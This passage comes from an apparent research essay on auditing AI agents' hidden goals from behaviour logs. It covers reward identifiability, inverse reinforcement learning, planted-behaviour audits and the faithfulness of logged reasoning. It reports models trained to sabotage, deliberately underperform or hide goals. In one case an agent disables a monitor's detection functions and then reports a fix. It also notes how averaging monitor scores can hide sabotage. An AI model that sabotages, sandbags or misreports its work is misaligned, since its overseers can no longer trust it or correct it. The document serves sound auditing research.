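An auditor who recovered the shaped reward might conclude that the agent values testing for its own sake. Under the original reward, the agent tests only because tested work is worth more. The auditor could not tell from any log of this agent which explanation is right.

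#### How much stays open

Cao and colleagues count how much of the reward remains unknown when an agent usually, but not always, picks the better action. With n states and k actions, a reward for each pair of state and action consists of nk numbers. The agent's policy provides only k − 1 independent probabilities per state, because they have to add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, however long the log is. With five states and four actions, the auditor can learn 15 independent numbers from the policy, but needs 20 to determine the reward.

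An agent that never makes mistakes reveals even less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards are compatible with various kinds of data. A perfect agent shows only which action is best, while an imperfect agent's error rate also indicates how much worse the alternatives are. The data also barely constrain a perfect agent's reward in states it never visits.

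Skalse and colleagues also show why a reward learned in one environment can fail in another. Suppose a command succeeds half the time. A reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure averages 2, and so does a reward of 0 for success and 4 for failure, so both explain the same behavior. If the command always succeeds in a new environment, running it is worth 4 under the first reward and 0 under the second. They prove that the learned reward can take any value wherever the odds have changed, although this result holds only for rewards that depend on an action's outcome.

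### A goal and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop our earlier assumption that the auditor knows how the agent turns its goal into actions. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy p(R). The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

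For any planner p, they define an opposite planner −p that does with each reward what p would do with its negative: −p(R) = p(−R). It follows that

−p(−R) = p(R)

If p is perfectly rational, −p is perfectly anti-rational, meaning it always chooses the worst action by its own standard. A rational agent that wants to help its user therefore acts exactly like an anti-rational agent that wants to harm the user. Watching them in more environments doesn't tell them apart, because they act alike in all of them.

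The second story can't be dismissed as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that the two stories are about equally simple because they differ only by two minus signs. Some useless explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent has no preferences and just happens to follow this policy. In another, it gets one point for each action it took. These are so simple because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and they contain hardly anything else.

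The paper is about inferring human preferences, but its argument uses nothing specific to people. It concludes that an observer needs what it calls normative assumptions, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that behavior alone cannot supply them.

An auditor who only wants to predict an agent's actions doesn't need to know whether it is competently pursuing an ordinary goal or incompetently pursuing the reverse goal, because both explanations predict the same actions everywhere. The first explanation is also far more plausible, since developers train agents to succeed at tasks.

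A related question, whether a bad result was a mistake or intended, is harder to dismiss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a language-model judge looked for flaws that might indicate subtle sabotage and found some in the work of models not trained to sabotage.

### What assumptions and experiments add

With suitable assumptions, experiments can considerably shrink the set of possible goals. Cao and colleagues prove that if a reward depends only on the state and the action, observing an agent with that reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant. A false reward of this kind fits one environment because it matches the odds of where each action leads there, so it will generally fail in an environment where those odds are different enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple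 experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition the two environments must meet. Potential shaping as defined above also depends on the next state, and it leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. These experiments therefore can't rule out a shaped reward, although a shaped reward predicts the same best actions as the original.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an auditor who can freely choose what each action leads to can recover an agent's reward as completely as theory allows with only a logarithmic number of experiments. A log alone is not enough for this, because the auditor has to run the agent in environments designed for the purpose.

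However, language-model agents are unlikely to meet these assumptions, according to Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The assumptions are that the agent observes everything relevant, maximizes its utility optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments.

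#### Predicting without knowing the goal exactly

An auditor may not need to identify an agent's goal if all the goals consistent with the logs lead to the same decisions where it matters to the auditor. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate when past behavior rules out a future decision. They assume that the agent maximizes a known measure of success and has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in the environment where the auditor observed it.

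In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. For the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is in a certain range, A always works and B works half the time. The AI then has to treat people whose blood pressure another drug has moved into that range. A looks like the better choice, but the data do not show how the other 60% of patients would respond after such a change. The AI might believe that A would help all of them and B none, or the reverse. The advantage it expects from A is therefore

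0.4 × (1 − 0.5) ± 0.6

or anything from −0.4 to 0.8. The auditor can't rule out either treatment.

More generally, if the old data cover a share c of the cases and one option does better by g in those cases, the auditor can rule out the worse option only if cg > 1 − c. With g = 0.5, the data must cover more than two thirds of the cases. Observing the agent in more environments narrows the range. If the agent knows that something has changed but not what, its past behavior doesn't rule out any decision.

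A hidden goal widens the range again. If the auditor knows nothing about how the hidden goal relates to the measured one, any decision remains possible. If at least 90% of successes by the official measure are also successes by the hidden measure, the lower end of the range falls from −0.4 to −0.64, so the behavior still carries some information. But the auditor has to get the 90% figure from somewhere else, because the log shows only the official measure.

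### Attempts on language models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a known reward from two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the outputs. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy.

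An auditor with only a log could not have repeated this experiment, because the method used the original model's internal representations of the text. The method also learned by comparing non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic ones from the original, so the researchers had already sorted the examples by the property they wanted to find. The experiment shows that a method can recover a reward when the analyst knows roughly what it concerns, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal lacks that knowledge.

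*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) produces rewards that a person can read. A language model writes candidate reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search improves them until they explain an expert's recorded behavior. New agents trained on these rewards performed well in simulated control tasks, a grid world and phone tasks. However, good performance isn't enough to tell a reward from its shaped versions. The rewards in the two columns of the testing example would train equally good coding agents but suggest different motives to a reader.

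Even a clear pattern may have several explanations. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B walk through small mazes described in text. In mazes where it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. In mazes with a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Its mistakes were rare, but 75% of them took it toward the key.

The agent may value keys, or it may have confused this maze with one that had a door, since the instructions explained the symbols for both keys and doors. The existing traces fit both explanations. An experimenter could change the instructions so that keys do nothing and see whether the agent is still drawn to them.

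### When the trigger never occurs

If two policies agree in every situation that occurs in a log and differ only in other situations, both give the log the same probability, so the log contains no evidence for one over the other. Any method that learns only from this log will produce the same description for both, whether that description is a state machine, a program or a set of clusters.

One of the models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built for *AuditBench* gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. If a hospital used this model, the log would contain only ordinary feedback. A behavioral model inferred from that log could describe every conversation correctly and contain no sign of the favoritism.

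Rare triggers cause a milder version of this problem, as the sample-size bound for state machines implies. If a trigger occurs in one run in 10,000, a log of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not containing it. Hodoscope's method of comparing groups of runs can reveal behavior that nobody thought to look for, but only if the trigger occurs in at least one group.

### What many runs can reveal

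There is still a good argument for examining logs. A hidden goal can cause harm only by changing the agent's actions, and a complete log of the agent's deployment includes those actions.

A hidden goal may change an agent's behavior too little to notice in any single run. Suppose a coding agent often has to choose between two equivalent cloud services. It would pick each half the time if it had no preference, but it is secretly loyal to one and picks that one 55% of the time. An auditor using a standard test needs about 784 choices (2.8² × 0.25/0.05²) to detect this difference 80% of the time. If the auditor has to estimate the 50% baseline from another agent's log, each log needs twice as many choices.

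This would show a preference but not the reason for it. The agent may favor one service because its training data contained more examples of how to use it. An auditor with access to the agent could give the favored service an unfamiliar name, or write equally good documentation for both services. If the preference disappears, familiarity is the better explanation.

### Audits with a known answer

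Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a goal or behavior in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report the results of two such audits. In one, by Marks and colleagues in 2025, three of four teams found a hidden objective in a model that had learned to exploit the way its training rewarded it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. These results are relevant to logs, but a log reader usually has less to work with than even a black-box auditor, who can ask the model new questions.

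Sheshadri and colleagues then ran such audits on a much larger scale. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as deferring to users who are wrong, and to avoid admitting it. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to discourage confessions, which gave 56 models. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

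| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and many answers whose openings another model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat and many user messages generated by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

None of the tools that read or changed the model's internal activations did as well as the last three. Generating user messages can help when ordinary chat rarely exposes a behavior, as with the model that favored Anthropic's researchers. When the investigator had that model write messages as the user, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, which suggested the trigger. The investigator then found the favoritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. This is still black-box evidence, but a log would contain it only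 if someone had already prompted the model this way.

The transcripts from the earlier audit are the closest thing to a log in this experiment. With them, the investigator identified the models that defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 without them. But the transcripts lowered the overall success rate, partly because investigators who read the summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. The transcripts also came from a standard set of scenarios that did not cover every planted behavior.

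Having the evidence did not guarantee the right conclusion. One model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The summaries described this directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy. Also, most of the 14 targets are behaviors rather than goals, and an investigator can correctly report that a model invents citations without knowing why it does so.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that nobody knows which type future models will resemble, and that behaviors that come from narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise in other ways.

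#### Three saboteurs and two benign models

The audit by Treutlein and colleagues depended more on reading traces. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, without training them to hide it from an audit, and added two benign versions. An automated agent then tested the models in simulated situations and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly.

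In one transcript, the agent had to repair a monitor that kept running out of memory. It changed several of the monitor's detection functions to return empty lists, then reported that it had fixed the problem. In a model whose alphabet is search, edit, test and submit, this would look like any other repair. The auditor could recognize the sabotage only by reading the edits.

The automated summary report identified just one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts nearly always described the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when the system combined thousands of them. Suppose that 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for sabotage and the rest average 3. The average is then 3.03, and nobody would notice the difference. The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Aggregation helps detect a slight preference spread over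 many runs, but it can hide strong evidence that appears in only a few.

The saboteurs also stood out less because the two benign models used as a baseline misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, all three would have been easy to identify from their average scores.

These saboteurs sometimes wrote down what they were doing, which made them easier to detect. But they rarely committed obvious sabotage outside Anthropic-related work, and Treutlein and colleagues conclude that it should be difficult to distinguish them from benign models without data from the right setting. Anthropic had such data, but a customer who examined only its own log might have found very little.

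### Whether logged reasoning shows what drives the action

One saboteur explicitly stated in its trace that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. But auditors can't count on agents to write down their real reasons, so they still have to infer them. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and stated reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that did not determine the outcome.

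Two experiments from October 2026 show that the text often influences the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision that led to a different action. In 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that had originally followed the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that had originally followed the prompt. The first tenth of the reasoning was enough to produce this effect.

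In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to move files after a notice in the history that the set of locked files had changed. The model Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 37 cases and the locked one in 4 when it used its own reasoning. When it was given reasoning written for a history with different lock information, it moved the unlocked file in 4 cases and the locked one in 39.

These swaps show that changing the text can change the action, but not that the text mentions everything behind the action. An approval-seeking agent might write, "A short summary will be clearest for the user", and then leave out the bug. Replacing that sentence might lead the agent to report the bug, but the wish for approval that produced the sentence would appear nowhere in the trace.

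*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to questions, and models changed their answers without mentioning these features in their explanations. Because an explanation can omit what influenced an action, its agreement with the action is only weak evidence of honesty, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) argues for robots.

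An agent's reasoning can also be wrong without being dishonest. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* finds that agents generally carry out the decisions they state, but fail to draw the correct conclusions from their own reasoning. An auditor who wants to predict the next action should therefore rely more on the stated decision than on the argument behind it. The paper also warns that software that extracts conclusions from free text can misread them, making agents look less faithful than they are.

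A written admission of a hidden goal is a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that there is no such goal. To measure how weak, an auditor with access to the agent can add an influence that should not matter, such as a note that the user prefers a particular answer, and confirm through repeated runs that it changes the agent's actions. The share of affected runs in which the agent mentions the note in its reasoning roughly indicates how often its logs would reveal a similar motive.
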